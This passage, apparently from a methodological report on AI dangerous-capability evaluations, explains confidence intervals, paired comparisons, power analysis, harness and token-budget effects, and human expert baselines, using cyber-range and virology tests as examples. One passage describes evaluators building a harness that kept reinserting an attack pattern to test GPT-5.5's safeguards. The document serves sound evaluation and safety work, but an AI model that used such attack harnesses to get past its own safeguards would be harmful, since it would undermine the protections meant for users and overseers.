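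clustered standard error = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different items i and j in the same cluster. If related items tend to be right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

Miller found that, with real results from Anthropic's models, the correction roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in several languages. Suppose our 50 troubleshooting questions came from ten experiments, five from each, and results within an experiment had a correlation of 0.5. The standard error would rise from 7 to about 12 points, and the interval would run from 32% to 80%.

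Repeated runs of one item are related too, and treating them as separate items can make a result look far more precise than it is. In the earlier example, the model passed 280 of 500 runs, with ten runs on each of 50 items. Using n = 500 in the simple formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points. If the model solved 28 items every time and the other 22 never, the extra runs provided no new information about the average, and the correct figure is still about 7 points. Miller recommends averaging the runs for each item first, then calculating the standard error from the 50 averages.

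Comparisons between models are often more precise than readers expect, provided that both models took the same items. Suppose two models take a 200-item test, and the first scores 60% and the second 66%. Their standard errors are about 3.5 and 3.3 points. If all we know is the two scores, the standard error of the difference is:

√( 3.46² + 3.35² ) ≈ 4.8 points

The difference of 6 points is then only about 1.2 standard errors. Its 95% interval runs from −3 to +15 points, so the evaluators can't rule out that the first model is better.

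Now suppose the evaluators publish the results for each item. Both models got 112 items right and 60 wrong. Only the second model solved another 20, and only the first solved the remaining 8. The 172 items on which they agreed tell us nothing about which model is better, but the simple calculation treated their varying difficulty as a source of uncertainty. A paired analysis avoids this by giving each item a difference score of +1, −1 or 0. The average difference is still 6 points, but the standard deviation of the 200 difference scores is about 0.37, so the standard error is:

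0.37 / √200 ≈ 2.6 points

The difference is now 2.3 standard errors, and its interval runs from about 1 to 11 points. An exact test that uses only the 28 items on which the models disagreed gives p ≈ 0.04. The second model does seem to be better, and finding this out required no further testing.

Miller recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the models' item scores, which is about 0.71 in this example. Developers who can't release dangerous questions can still publish those three numbers. They could also report how many items both models solved, how many only one solved and how many neither solved, which would reveal nothing about the questions.

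### Small tests

Formulas based on the standard error rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals* that "many" should mean at least a few hundred. A large share of dangerous-capability tests have fewer items than that, because the items are expensive to write and run.

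They tested several methods on simulated results, for which they knew the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. Then they counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. On the small tests, this share fell well below the stated confidence level for both the standard formula and the bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly resamples the observed results. Wilson's interval and a simple Bayesian interval came close to the stated level at every size. The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called "exact", was wider than necessary.

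A model with a true success rate of 10% will fail all ten of ten runs about 35% of the time. When it does, the standard formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the model can never succeed. The supposed 95% interval therefore contains the true rate at most about 65% of the time. For the same ten failures, Wilson's method gives an interval from 0% to 28%. Evaluators would need about 380 failures in a row to lower the upper end to 1%.

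A model that failed every attempt may be unable to do the task, or it might succeed one time in five over more attempts. The sentence reporting the failures should also give the number of attempts and the upper end of the interval for the success rate.

For a single success rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian interval is based on the initial assumption that all success rates are equally likely. After 3 successes in 10 runs, it extends from about 11% to 61%, almost the same as Wilson's. For comparisons between models, they recommend Bayesian intervals because Fisher's exact test is too conservative on small samples and will miss some real differences. However, no reasonable method would make a comparison of 3 successes against 6 conclusive.

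Related items make intervals on small tests even less reliable. In a further simulation, Miller's clustered formula also gave intervals that were too narrow when there were few clusters. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate had the right coverage at every size. The 32%–80% range for our ten experiments is therefore probably still too narrow.

Bayesian methods require an assumption about likely success rates before the test, and critics may see the choice of assumption as a way to influence the result. When Bowyer and colleagues repeated their simulations with assumptions that did not match how they had generated the data, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the standard ones. Evaluators can also state their assumption and publish the counts, so that readers who disagree with it can redo the calculation.

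### These items or items like them

A confidence interval also depends on what the score is supposed to represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published by the American standards agency NIST as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes two measures. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact items in the test. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all the similar items that the test could have included.

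The best estimate of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy may be the same 56%, but the uncertainty differs. If a model answered all 50 questions ten times and gave the same answers each time, evaluators would know its benchmark accuracy almost exactly. Their estimate of its generalized accuracy would still have a standard error of 7 points, because another 50 questions might have been easier or harder for the model. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

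Claims about danger nearly always concern generalized accuracy, because the worry is that a model could help a novice with problems like the 50 on the test, not just those 50. Benchmark accuracy is enough for narrower claims, such as that a new version of a model answers more of the same questions correctly than the old one.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three general benchmarks and analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each item's difficulty together. In a basic version, the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the ratio between the chances of being right and wrong) equal the model's ability minus the item's difficulty, and the difficulties follow a bell curve. Because the method uses all the results at once, it produced narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. The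 extra precision depends on further assumptions, such as the shape of that bell curve, and evaluators need to check and disclose them.

Mixed models also estimate how difficult each test question is. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, these estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. A developer that sorts dangerous tasks into "novice" and "expert" levels might find the same thing, and would then have little reason to be reassured if a model passed only the novice tasks.

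The method can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In NIST's example, there were two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On one, which involved reading tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the other, which involved judging logical arguments, they were less consistent on each question and varied less between questions. More runs would help evaluators estimate the average on the logic task more precisely, but for the table task they would mainly need more questions.

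### Why more runs do not replace more items

Miller's formula for the variance of an average score (the square of its standard error) makes the same point precisely. With n items and K runs of each, it is:

variance = ( variation between items + inconsistency within items / K ) / n

More runs per item reduce only the second term, while more items reduce both. In Miller's example, the chance of solving an item varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the test, so the variance between items is 1/12 and the average variance within items is 1/6. Going from one run per item to two cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and going to four cuts it by half. Even infinitely many runs would cut it by only two-thirds, which evaluators could also achieve by running three times as many items once each.

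"The Last Ones" is an extreme case because it is a single item. The interval from 11% to 60% describes how often Mythos Preview would complete this particular network. A thousand more runs would narrow that interval to a few percentage points, but would not show whether the model is unusually good at exploiting the kinds of flaws AISI happened to build in. "Cooling Tower" gave useful evidence on that question, because the April version of Mythos Preview could not complete it. However, AISI cautions that the model got stuck in ordinary office systems and never reached the industrial part the test was meant to examine.

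Adding items has limits too, because a model's score also depends on its harness. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed about 30,000 runs on 22 agent benchmarks to find out how reliably they rank models. Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models:

reliability = M / ( M + T/t + H/h + R/(t × h) )

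M is the variance between models. T and H measure how much the models' relative performance changes from task to task and from harness to harness, and R is the remaining random variation. The numbers of tasks and harnesses are t and h. Adding tasks shrinks every error term towards zero except H/h. If H is as large as M and the evaluators use two harnesses, reliability cannot exceed 0.67, however many tasks they add.

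Many of the benchmarks had results from only two or three harnesses. With so few harnesses, adding any number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and harness were very reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994, but the reliability of rankings of the underlying models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. A company choosing a finished product can rely on the rankings of combinations. Assessing what a model could do for an attacker requires rankings of the underlying models, since attackers can build their own harnesses.

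The choice of tasks also matters when the budget is fixed. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of rankings across diverse tasks from about 0.44 to 0.75. Their data come from ordinary work such as programming and customer service, so the figures may not apply to cyber-attacks or biology. Still, ten runs on each of five simulated networks would probably be more informative than fifty runs on one.

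### What a test is able to detect

Before running a test, evaluators can calculate how large a difference it would be likely to detect. This is power analysis. Power is the probability that a test will find a real difference of a given size, and evaluators usually aim for 80%. For a paired comparison with a 5% risk of a false alarm, Miller's formula for the smallest detectable difference is:

δ = 2.8 × √( ( ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B ) / n )

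The 2.8 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm rate. ω² measures how much the gap between the models' true success rates varies across items. σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each model's results vary between runs on the same item, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs. Evaluators can estimate ω², σ_A² and σ_B² from earlier tests.

Miller finds that, with plausible values, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,000 items, even if results don't vary between runs. If they do vary, a 198-item test can detect a difference of about 13 points with one run per item and 7.5 points with ten. For our 50-item test, the same values give a smallest detectable difference of 26 points with one run per item and 15 with ten, and even unlimited runs would only reduce it to 13. The test would therefore probably fail to detect a new model's rise in true score from 56% to 66%.

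A smaller test is more likely to show no significant difference between a new model and the last one, even if the new one is more dangerous. Evaluators who report no significant difference should therefore state the smallest difference they could have detected and give a confidence interval for the difference. An interval from −2 to +3 points supports the claim that little has changed, while one from −12 to +20 is compatible with a large increase in danger.

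By the same calculation, if the true success rates on "The Last Ones" are 30% and 60%, evaluators would need roughly 40 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 100 million tokens a run, that is up to 8 billion tokens. AISI may reasonably decide to spend the money on building another network instead, but it should then leave open which model is better at this one.

### Error bars

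Charts often show uncertainty as error bars, which are hard to interpret without a label. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo (2026) finds that AI companies usually plot one standard error either side of the score, if they show error bars at all. On a large test, such a bar has only about a 68% chance of covering the true value, but readers tend to assume it almost certainly does. For a score of 56% on 50 items, the bar would run from 49% to 63%, about half the width of the 95% interval.

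Some error bars have labels that don't help readers much. Scale AI's leaderboard calls its bars a "range". Anthropic described some of its bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", without specifying whether they were standard errors or confidence intervals. If the resampling took place only within problems, the bars would reflect variation between runs but not the choice of problems. They would then describe the model's accuracy on that benchmark, although most readers would take them to describe its ability in general. Arawjo recommends clearly labelled 95% confidence intervals and credits METR with using them.

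The shaded bands in AISI's charts for "The Last Ones" show the lowest and highest results at each token budget. The captions say so, but a reader could still mistake the bands for confidence intervals. A confidence interval gets narrower with more runs, while the gap between the lowest and highest results tends to get wider. If scores follow a bell curve, that gap averages about 2.3 standard deviations with 5 runs and 3.5 with 15. In the April chart, AISI had 15 runs of some models at budgets up to 10 million tokens and only 5 beyond that, a change it marked with a dashed line. The bands for those models could narrow at that point even if the models had become no more consistent.

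Readers also tend to check whether two error bars overlap, which is a poor test of whether a difference is significant, even when the bars are 95% intervals. Arawjo notes that when two such intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.006, so the difference can still be significant when they overlap slightly. With paired results, it can be significant even when they overlap a lot. In the 200-item example, the separate intervals are 53% to 67% and 59% to 73%, and a reader comparing the bars would conclude that the models were indistinguishable. A chart comparing two models should therefore plot the difference between them, with its own interval.

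## Model version, tools, effort and budget

A confidence interval accounts for random variation between runs and, if it treats the test items as a sample, for the choice of items. It doesn't account for changes in the model version, tools or spending limit, any of which can move a score by more than the interval's width. Evaluators therefore need to fix these conditions before a test and publish them with the result.

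### The tested version and its safeguards

Developers save snapshots of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and several may share the same name. AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. The newer one performed better, so AISI warned that its estimates of frontier capabilities can change with later iterations of a model, even without a new release. A report that said only "Mythos Preview" would not tell readers which checkpoint was tested. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* explains in one sentence that it used the newer checkpoint and which earlier AISI publications used each one.

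A model report should also say how the tested snapshot relates to the released one. If training continued after the tests, the report should say what kind of training and whether the developer repeated any tests. A little extra training on tone probably won't affect a model's knowledge of virology, but extra training on programming could easily make it better at hacking.

Refusal training changes the model itself, so switching off its filters and monitors doesn't remove all its safeguards. To measure what the model can do without safeguards, evaluators also need a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained not to refuse. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators who can use only the commercial product may mistake its guardrails for a lack of ability. Rate limits may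 also prevent them from doing enough runs. With access to both versions, they can measure the model's ability and then see how much of it the safeguards block.

A helpful-only version is trained differently from the released model, which could have damaged its other skills. Developers should say how they made it and check whether the two models score about the same on harmless questions, as they should.

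Outside evaluators also need enough time. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also want evaluators to keep access to a version after the developer replaces it, since nobody can repeat a test on a model that is no longer available.

The same version of a model can perform differently depending on which provider runs it, especially if anyone can download the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers may limit how much text a model can take in at once, or store its parameters at lower precision to save memory (quantisation). It advises evaluators to run a few test items first and investigate if the results fall well below the developer's published scores.

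### Effort, prompts, tools and feedback

Many models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering, and a temperature setting, which controls how random their output is. Evaluators should report both. A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers, because how a provider groups requests can also affect the output.

The effort setting can change a result a lot. After launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench from 5.5% to 11.5%. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the higher figure reflects a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell. Both figures are useful if labelled, because the lower one describes what a customer could get from the model and the higher one is closer to what a thief could get.

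Evaluators usually adjust their prompts to help a model perform well. If they do this on the same items they use for the final score, the prompts may suit only those items. The International Network suggests, as a starting point, experimenting on two to five items, tuning on 70–80% of the test and keeping the remaining 20–30% for the final score. On our 50-item troubleshooting test, that would leave 10 to 15 items. With 12 items, the standard error of a 56% score would be 14 percentage points, twice the error with all 50 items. The network says the absolute size of each set matters more than the percentages, and a 50-item test is too short to split. A developer could instead tune its prompts on harmless laboratory questions in the same format.

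ARC Prize, a non-profit organisation that tests models on puzzles, gives them no extra tools by default and declares any exceptions in a published configuration file. It rules out web search, which could leak its questions. Evaluators of biological risk also worry about leaks, but a novice using a model would have a search engine too, so evaluators who switch off search should say so and explain that the score may be too low.

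Evaluators also decide whether to tell a model that its answer was wrong. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers let models submit repeated answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The share of runs with a correct answer rose by 25 percentage points after the first submission when models were told after each answer whether it was right, and by 9 points when they weren't. Even the 9-point rise is generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, whether or not the model knew which one.

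In AISI's cyber tests, models were told whether they had completed the task. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, since an intruder can see whether a stolen password works. It would be less realistic for growing a virus, where a novice might wait weeks for a result and still not know what went wrong.

### Three kinds of claim

Whether a set-up is appropriate depends on what the evaluators want to show. OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 distinguishes three kinds of claim.

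In a claim about **strong elicitation**, a model can do a certain kind of task when evaluators try to get its best performance. The evaluators should use the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably be expected to have, and may tailor them to the model. Their report should explain why the set-up fairly represents what such a user would have.

A **controlled comparison** is a claim that one model outperforms another under the same conditions. It requires the same tasks, scoring and budget, and either a shared harness or a fixed set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. OpenAI cites METR's estimates of how long a task models can complete. For each batch of estimates, METR uses one set of tasks, one scoring method and a small number of harnesses. When it expanded its tasks and changed its testing software, it re-evaluated models under the new set-up.

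A claim about **safeguard robustness** means that a model's protections can withstand a certain kind of attacker, so evaluators should try the strongest attack that such an attacker could plausibly mount on a stated budget. AISI's experts used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that inserted the attack pattern they had found for GPT-5.5 into the conversation and kept it there from turn to turn. Typing prompts by hand would have supported only a narrower claim about resistance to simple attacks. Testing with too large a budget can also mislead, by making safeguards look weak against attackers who could never have that budget.

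Under the International Network's guidance of July 2026, answers should always be graded comparably, but the conditions for producing them may vary with the purpose of the test, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do. The guidance excludes agentic tests but says that many of its practices apply to them, and this one clearly does. Two companies could reasonably give their own models different harnesses to find out how dangerous each is. But if one company awarded partial credit and the other didn't, nobody could tell from the scores which model was more dangerous.

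### When performance keeps rising with the budget

Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on AISI's simulated networks by up to 59%. OpenAI cites this figure without saying whether it is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. A relative increase, such as from 10 steps to 16, is more likely. On the 32-step network "The Last Ones", a rise of 59 percentage points would mean 19 more steps, but Claude Opus 4.6 averaged only 16 steps in total with 100 million tokens.

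Many criminals could afford a tenfold increase in budget. The Next Web reports that GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those rates, 100 million tokens cost between $1,000 and $5,000, depending on the mix of input and output.

Larger budgets help much more on some tests than others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares scores at the budgets that evaluators typically use with scores at much larger ones:

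| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

A small gain from a larger budget doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit. The harness may manage long conversations badly, or a time limit may stop the model before it runs out of tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, faulty tasks may also be partly responsible, since a model can't solve an impossible problem however large its budget is.

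To judge whether a model is still improving at the largest budget, B, the researchers calculate a slope from its score y at that budget and at half of it:

slope = ( y(B) − y(B/2) ) / log₁₀ 2

The slope is in percentage points per tenfold increase in budget. They treat a slope below 1 as weak growth, so the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points. By this measure, all ten models they examined on AISI's shorter hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On "The Last Ones", three of five were still improving at 100 million. The other two were Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seemed unable to get further, and the newer Mythos Preview, which levelled off at a high score.

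The threshold is very sensitive on a test as small as "The Last Ones". With five runs of 32 steps each, one extra step in one run adds about 0.6 points and gives a slope of about 2. A "still improving" result could therefore reflect almost no improvement, so evaluators should publish the underlying scores as well as the slope.

A score that is still rising at the largest budget is a lower bound on what the model could do with more resources. OpenAI recommends describing it as performance under a particular harness and budget, not as a ceiling on the model's capability. For Opus 4.6, a report could accurately say, "With 100 million tokens per run and this harness, the model completed 16 of 32 steps on average, and that average was still rising when the budget ran out." Writing that it "can complete half of the attack" would make the limit sound like a property of the model.

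Chance still affects a lower bound, so 3 successes in 10 runs don't guarantee a success rate of at least 30%. The bound also applies only to attackers with at least the tested budget, and the score may be too high for those with less money.

A curve of score against budget covers attackers with large and small budgets. The horizontal axis should normally be logarithmic, so that each tenfold increase takes up the same distance, and the curve should stop at the largest budget tested. Evaluators should state which tokens they count and how many runs are behind each part of the curve. The AISI researchers count everything the tested model reads and writes, including its reasoning, but not the tokens used by the grading model. In one chart caption, AISI reports an average of ten runs for older models and five for newer ones, all with up to 2.5 million tokens.

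The report should also state the limits on turns and time, and the share of runs that each limit ended. On TerminalBench, a test of work at a computer's command line, about 34% of runs without feedback used up all their tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, only 2% did, and the researchers' software stopped the other 98% because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. More tokens might have helped some of the TerminalBench runs, but probably wouldn't have helped the runs stopped for repetition much unless the method also changed.

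Evaluators must also say how they divided the budget between runs. In one study, splitting the same number of tokens across ten runs instead of using them all in one raised the chance of at least one success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the chance rose by only three percentage points, and the three newest models did worse because they had fewer tokens in each run to work through a problem.

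### One model, two harnesses

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model on the same test, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. The games are harmless, but the case is useful because ARC Prize described the harnesses in detail.

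In the Standard harness, every model gets the same basic interface, with all the information it needs to solve the game. The model can write notes and carry them forward, but must choose what to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and, when the conversation gets long, replaces older material with a summary (compaction).

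ARC Prize tested both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort (costs are rounded to the nearest $1,000):

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
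| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The two headline scores are the best results for each harness, and they come from different effort levels. With effort held equal, the gap between the harnesses was 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. The harness mattered more than the effort setting, since Astra scored 34 points more with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Higher effort also usually cost less, perhaps because a model that understands a game sooner needs fewer turns, so an effort label is a poor substitute for a cost figure.

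ARC Prize's policy is to base each score on a single run, so the differences of a point or two in the Provider Adapter results may be due to chance. The policy also caps spending at $10,000 per run, but all twelve results in the table cost more than that, so readers can't tell what limit applied.

ARC Prize treats Astra's 62.7% as the like-for-like score because the Standard harness tests every company's models under the same conditions. The fair comparison is with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in ARC Prize's standard test. According to The Next Web, many reports, including its own, instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which credited the new model with the effect of the new harness.

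OpenAI had objected to the official harness five weeks before Astra's launch. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness kept Sol's past moves and brief notes but discarded its private reasoning after every action. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI argues that these settings better match real use, because it trains its models to work with them and uses them in its own products.

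This is a strong objection to using the Standard score as a measure of what a model can do. The Standard harness can also handicap some models more than others. A model that learned in training to rely on its hidden reasoning will lose more than one that learned to write good notes. ARC Prize answers that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. That is a reasonable demand in a test of general intelligence, but an attacker has no reason to accept the handicap. Any developer who uses OpenAI's service has access to the features that raised Astra's score.

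However, a tailored harness can contain a lot of its builders' own intelligence. The Decoder reports that, with a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Comparisons between tailored systems also depend on how hard each team worked on its harness. In the standard test, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and Astra scored 62.7%, but Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built. If each model used the best harness known for it, the test could hardly separate them.

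The objection to hand-crafted strategies is weaker for the Provider Adapter, because keeping the model's earlier reasoning and summarising a long conversation are useful for almost any long task. Evaluators who want to compare models should allow general features like these and exclude solutions built for particular tasks. If they want to know how dangerous a model is, they should allow both, because a criminal attacking one company's network can build tools for that network.

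OpenAI's suggestion of a fixed set of harnesses is probably the best compromise for comparisons. Evaluators would choose the set in advance, run every model in all of them and publish all the results, so that nobody could pick the most flattering harness afterwards. The set still needs to be chosen carefully. OpenAI proposes its own Codex CLI as a possible shared harness for coding agents, partly because its code is public, but OpenAI's models may well be better adapted to it than their rivals are. OpenAI also asks outside evaluators to test its models in Codex as a minimum, which is sensible when the aim is to measure those models' own capabilities. For tailored harnesses, evaluators should also disclose who built each one and roughly how many hours they spent on it, since a model may score lower than a rival because its harness received an afternoon of work rather than months.

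## Comparing models with human experts

People need elicitation as much as models do. An expert who is rushed, badly paid or using unfamiliar software will score below their ability, just as a model does in a poor harness. But while a model's low score can make it look safer than it is, an expert's low score lowers the baseline and, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, can make the model look riskier than it is.

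Evaluators recruit people anyway because comparisons with other models show only which model is better. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models on six chemistry and biology tests. Readers could see that the model had improved, but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model outscored the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. Some companies also define danger by comparison with people. Anthropic and OpenAI both treat a system that could automate a junior AI researcher's work as high risk.

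In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) used research on measurement and AI evaluation to develop a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines, then applied it to 115 published baselines. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and models reliably, although developers often claim "super-human" performance. McCaslin and colleagues, who draw on Wei's work, note that samples are often too small and that evaluators sometimes shorten the human test to save money. They add that some model reports claim a score "above human average" without specifying the comparison group.

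### Who counts as an expert

Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, describe their experts in unusual detail. Their test, from SecureBio, gives AI agents biology software and three tasks, such as designing short pieces of DNA that join into a longer one. For comparison, they recruited people with a doctorate in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent experience in industry. Each also needed at least a year of laboratory work in molecular biology and two years of programming in Python, and the researchers checked their CVs. These requirements would exclude a distinguished virologist who can't program. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of an expert and that other groups would score differently.

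Calling a comparison group "expert" isn't enough, because its members' qualifications can vary. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the results of scientific experiments, 74.4% of the mostly expert comparison group had doctorates, 17.9% had master's degrees and 7.7% had bachelor's degrees. Those percentages fit a group of 39 people, three of whom had only a bachelor's degree. The researchers also matched each person's field to the questions they answered.

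The right group of people for a human baseline depends on the claim being tested. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, which makes sense for judging whether a system has the general abilities of a person. That sample would be a poor baseline for virology, where most adults would score close to zero. A developer who says that a model could give novices a specialist's knowledge needs baselines from both novices and specialists, because the model would have to close the gap between their scores.

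The recruitment method also affects which experts take part. In a sample write-up by McCaslin and colleagues, a fictional developer finds 15 experts through a contractor's network, referrals from other participants and direct contact with people who have published relevant papers. The developer discloses that 13 of them work in the United States and that few have experience of weapons development. Referrals tend to bring in people who trained together and may share blind spots. The best specialists may be too busy to answer open advertisements.

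### Pay, time and tools

Liu and colleagues paid $200 for each finished task and allowed up to five hours, so someone who used all the time earned $40 an hour. They required "reasonable effort" but didn't tie payment to the score. McCaslin's sample developer pays $200 an hour, with bonuses for scores above 60%, 70% and 80%, and afterwards asks participants how hard they tried. Few evaluators will match that, but they should at least report what they paid and whether they paid more for better answers.

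Reports should also state how much time people were allowed and how much they used. Participants in ABC-Bench said they had used most of their five hours, which suggests that they were trying. But Liu and colleagues suspect that people would have done better with feedback between tasks, because some might have spent less time on background research and more on checking their work.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving people and models the same tools, instructions and response format, but tools that suit a model can handicap people. ABC-Bench asked for computer code because agents work well in code, whereas a biologist designing DNA fragments would more naturally use a dedicated design program or work by hand. Some participants made programming mistakes that reveal little about their skill in biology, and Liu and colleagues now recommend letting people use their normal tools.

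OpenAI's distinction between controlled comparison and strong elicitation also applies to comparisons with human experts. Identical tools suit comparing people and models under the same conditions. To find out whether a model surpasses what experts can do, an evaluator should let the experts work as they usually would. With enough money, an evaluator could test both ways and report two human scores.

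Decisions made after the test also affect human scores. Liu and colleagues corrected simple syntax errors, such as bad indentation, in people's code before scoring it, and excluded two incomplete submissions. Both choices probably raised the human average. They are defensible if the aim is to measure skill in biology, but giving up halfway is also a result, and readers should know how many people did so.

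### The virology test

All three model reports that Reed and colleagues examined used some version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, so its expert baseline has been very influential. Chow reports in *Why AI models could help prevent—or cause—the next pandemic* that PhD-level virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their declared fields. eWeek describes them as scientists who had a doctorate in virology or were working on one. Matching questions to their fields gave the virologists a better chance than a random selection would have, while a model had to answer questions from every field.

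On the same select-all format, o3 scored 44%, twice the virologists' average. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran every model ten times and found that o3 also did twice as well as expert virologists on the questions without images.

"Twice as good" partly reflects the select-all format, which magnifies differences in knowledge. If each question had four statements and test-takers judged each one independently, a score of 22% would correspond to judging 68% of statements correctly, and 44% to judging 81% correctly. o3 would still lead clearly, but its score would be about 1.2 times as high instead of twice as high.

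The virologists' low score is hard to interpret. The questions may be very difficult, as intended. Some answer keys may also reflect the habits of particular laboratories, in which case a virologist trained elsewhere would lose marks for sound advice. The comparison shows that o3's written answers matched the key more often than these virologists' did, but not that o3 would be more useful in the laboratory, where a virologist can look at the cells and run another test.

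*Beam Model Technical Report* covers only the questions without images and gives the experts' score on those, 21.1%. The adjustment made little difference in this case, but readers couldn't have known that in advance. The number of questions in the test has also changed. eWeek quotes a description with 322, while the Beam report gives a total of 279. Anyone who reuses a human score should therefore say which version of the test people took.

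A mismatch in question format can matter much more. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores to a chart of Google DeepMind's results, they put the virologists' select-all score beside the model's single-answer score. If the single-answer questions had four options, a model guessing at random could score 25% and appear to beat the virologists' 22.1%.

The results for o3, which took both versions, show how large the distortion is. Its single-answer score of 59% is 37 points above the virologists' average on the select-all version, but its lead shrinks to 22 points when both take the select-all version. Reed and colleagues put a note under the chart, but it would be better to leave out the human bar until some virologists have taken the single-answer version, because readers will compare adjacent bars despite the note.

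### Average, median and best

Liu and colleagues report that every model they tested beat the median expert on all three tasks. On the DNA design task, the 12 experts averaged 33%, with a standard error of 12 percentage points. The models averaged between 70% and 100%, not counting the attempts they refused.

The published figures reveal more about those 12 people than the average does. The paper gives each model's percentile among the experts, meaning the share of experts who scored lower. A model with 75% beat seven of the 12, and a model with 76% beat 11, so four experts must have scored about 75%. A model with a perfect score also beat only 11, so the remaining expert must have had full marks. Those five scores already account for the whole average:

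(4 × 75% + 100%) / 12 ≈ 33%

The other seven experts must therefore have scored zero or very close to it, which is consistent with the standard error. The median was about zero, so a model could beat it by scoring only slightly above zero. No expert scored near the average of 33%, since each either largely succeeded or failed completely. Liu and colleagues saw programming mistakes, so some of the zeros may have come from experts who understood the biology but wrote faulty code.

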